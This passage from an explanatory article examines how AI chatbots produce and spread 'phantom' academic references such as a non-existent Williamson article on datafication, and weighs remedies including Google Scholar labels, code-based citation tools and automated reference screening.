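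A model can also repeat its own inventions, as some did when Naser put the same request to them several times.

Search can mislead a model too. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson article. The answer was that the article existed, with a pointer to a page on another journal's website that only cited it. The paid version, which spent longer reasoning, sometimes found the Bluesky post that exposed the article as non-existent, but its answer depended on how Tay worded the question. Google Scholar blocks most automated access, so a model is more likely to find a non-existent article cited on a journal's page than to find its citation-only entry in Google Scholar.

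To investigate the cause, Spennemann asked ChatGPT 5-mini how it creates references. According to its output, it reconstructs them from learned patterns unless it verifies them. This explanation is plausible, but the output is weak evidence for it, because a model's description of its own workings is also generated text and may be wrong.

In his other, more informative experiment, Spennemann examined ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance and found that 9.2% of the references were hallucinated. One exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson phantom, so a chatbot can still give the phantom reference to a new author. The match doesn't show that the model had memorised the reference, because Spennemann treats the essays as a test of web-enabled AI, and the model may have found it online.

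Page numbers could help distinguish between the explanations. Two models might independently invent the title "Education Governance and Datafication", but they are very unlikely to independently choose pages 3515–3531. If models from different companies give that page range without web access, they almost certainly learned it from existing text. If they give it only with web access, they got it from the search. Nobody seems to have published this test.

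For now, guesswork best explains the varied versions. The exact repeats more likely come from copying or web search, although the same model may also make the same guess twice.

### Proposed remedies

Tay suggests that Google Scholar add warnings to citation-only entries, show where their details came from, or make the entries harder to reach. Users can already filter them out, but people who don't know what these entries are have no reason to. Removing them would also hide real books and reports, so a label such as "no document found" seems better. A label would not remove the false references from the papers, where other authors and search tools can still find them.

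A non-existent article is harder to remove from the literature than a bad one. A journal can retract a bad article, and databases can display the retraction notice. No journal published "Education Governance and Datafication", so nobody can retract it. Each journal that published a paper citing it would have to correct that paper, and some are unlikely to do so.

A public list of known phantoms might help. Searching it by title would work best, since the title seems to vary less than the other details. But the title is generic enough that somebody could publish a real article under it, and the list would miss phantoms nobody has noticed yet.

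Developers of academic search tools can prevent a model from inventing titles or page numbers by never letting it write references. In the design Tay describes, the tool gives each document in its database a code, and the model inserts only that code into its answer. Ordinary software then checks that the code belongs to a document the search retrieved and replaces the code with the stored reference.

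This works only with a fixed database, so general chatbots that search the open web can't easily copy it. The database must also be reliable. If it collected records from the DOI registry without further checks, it could include the 1,655 Zenodo papers, and the software would cite them without error. The design also doesn't ensure that a real source supports the sentence that cites it, as Tay emphasises in another article.

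Screening papers before publication would stop new phantom articles from gaining citations. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that scanning an entire conference's papers with their program, RefChecker, cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking the roughly 7 million publications of 2025 would cost about $280,000. People would still have to examine the flagged references, many of which would be genuine, and that would cost far more.

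A screening program also needs a strict rule about what counts as finding a work. If it accepts any web page that mentions the title, it will approve a non-existent article that is often cited, as ChatGPT did in Tay's test. It should require the document itself or a record from the publisher, and flag works that have neither so an editor can look for them. Even this rule would accept the Zenodo papers unless the program also checked that the journal existed.
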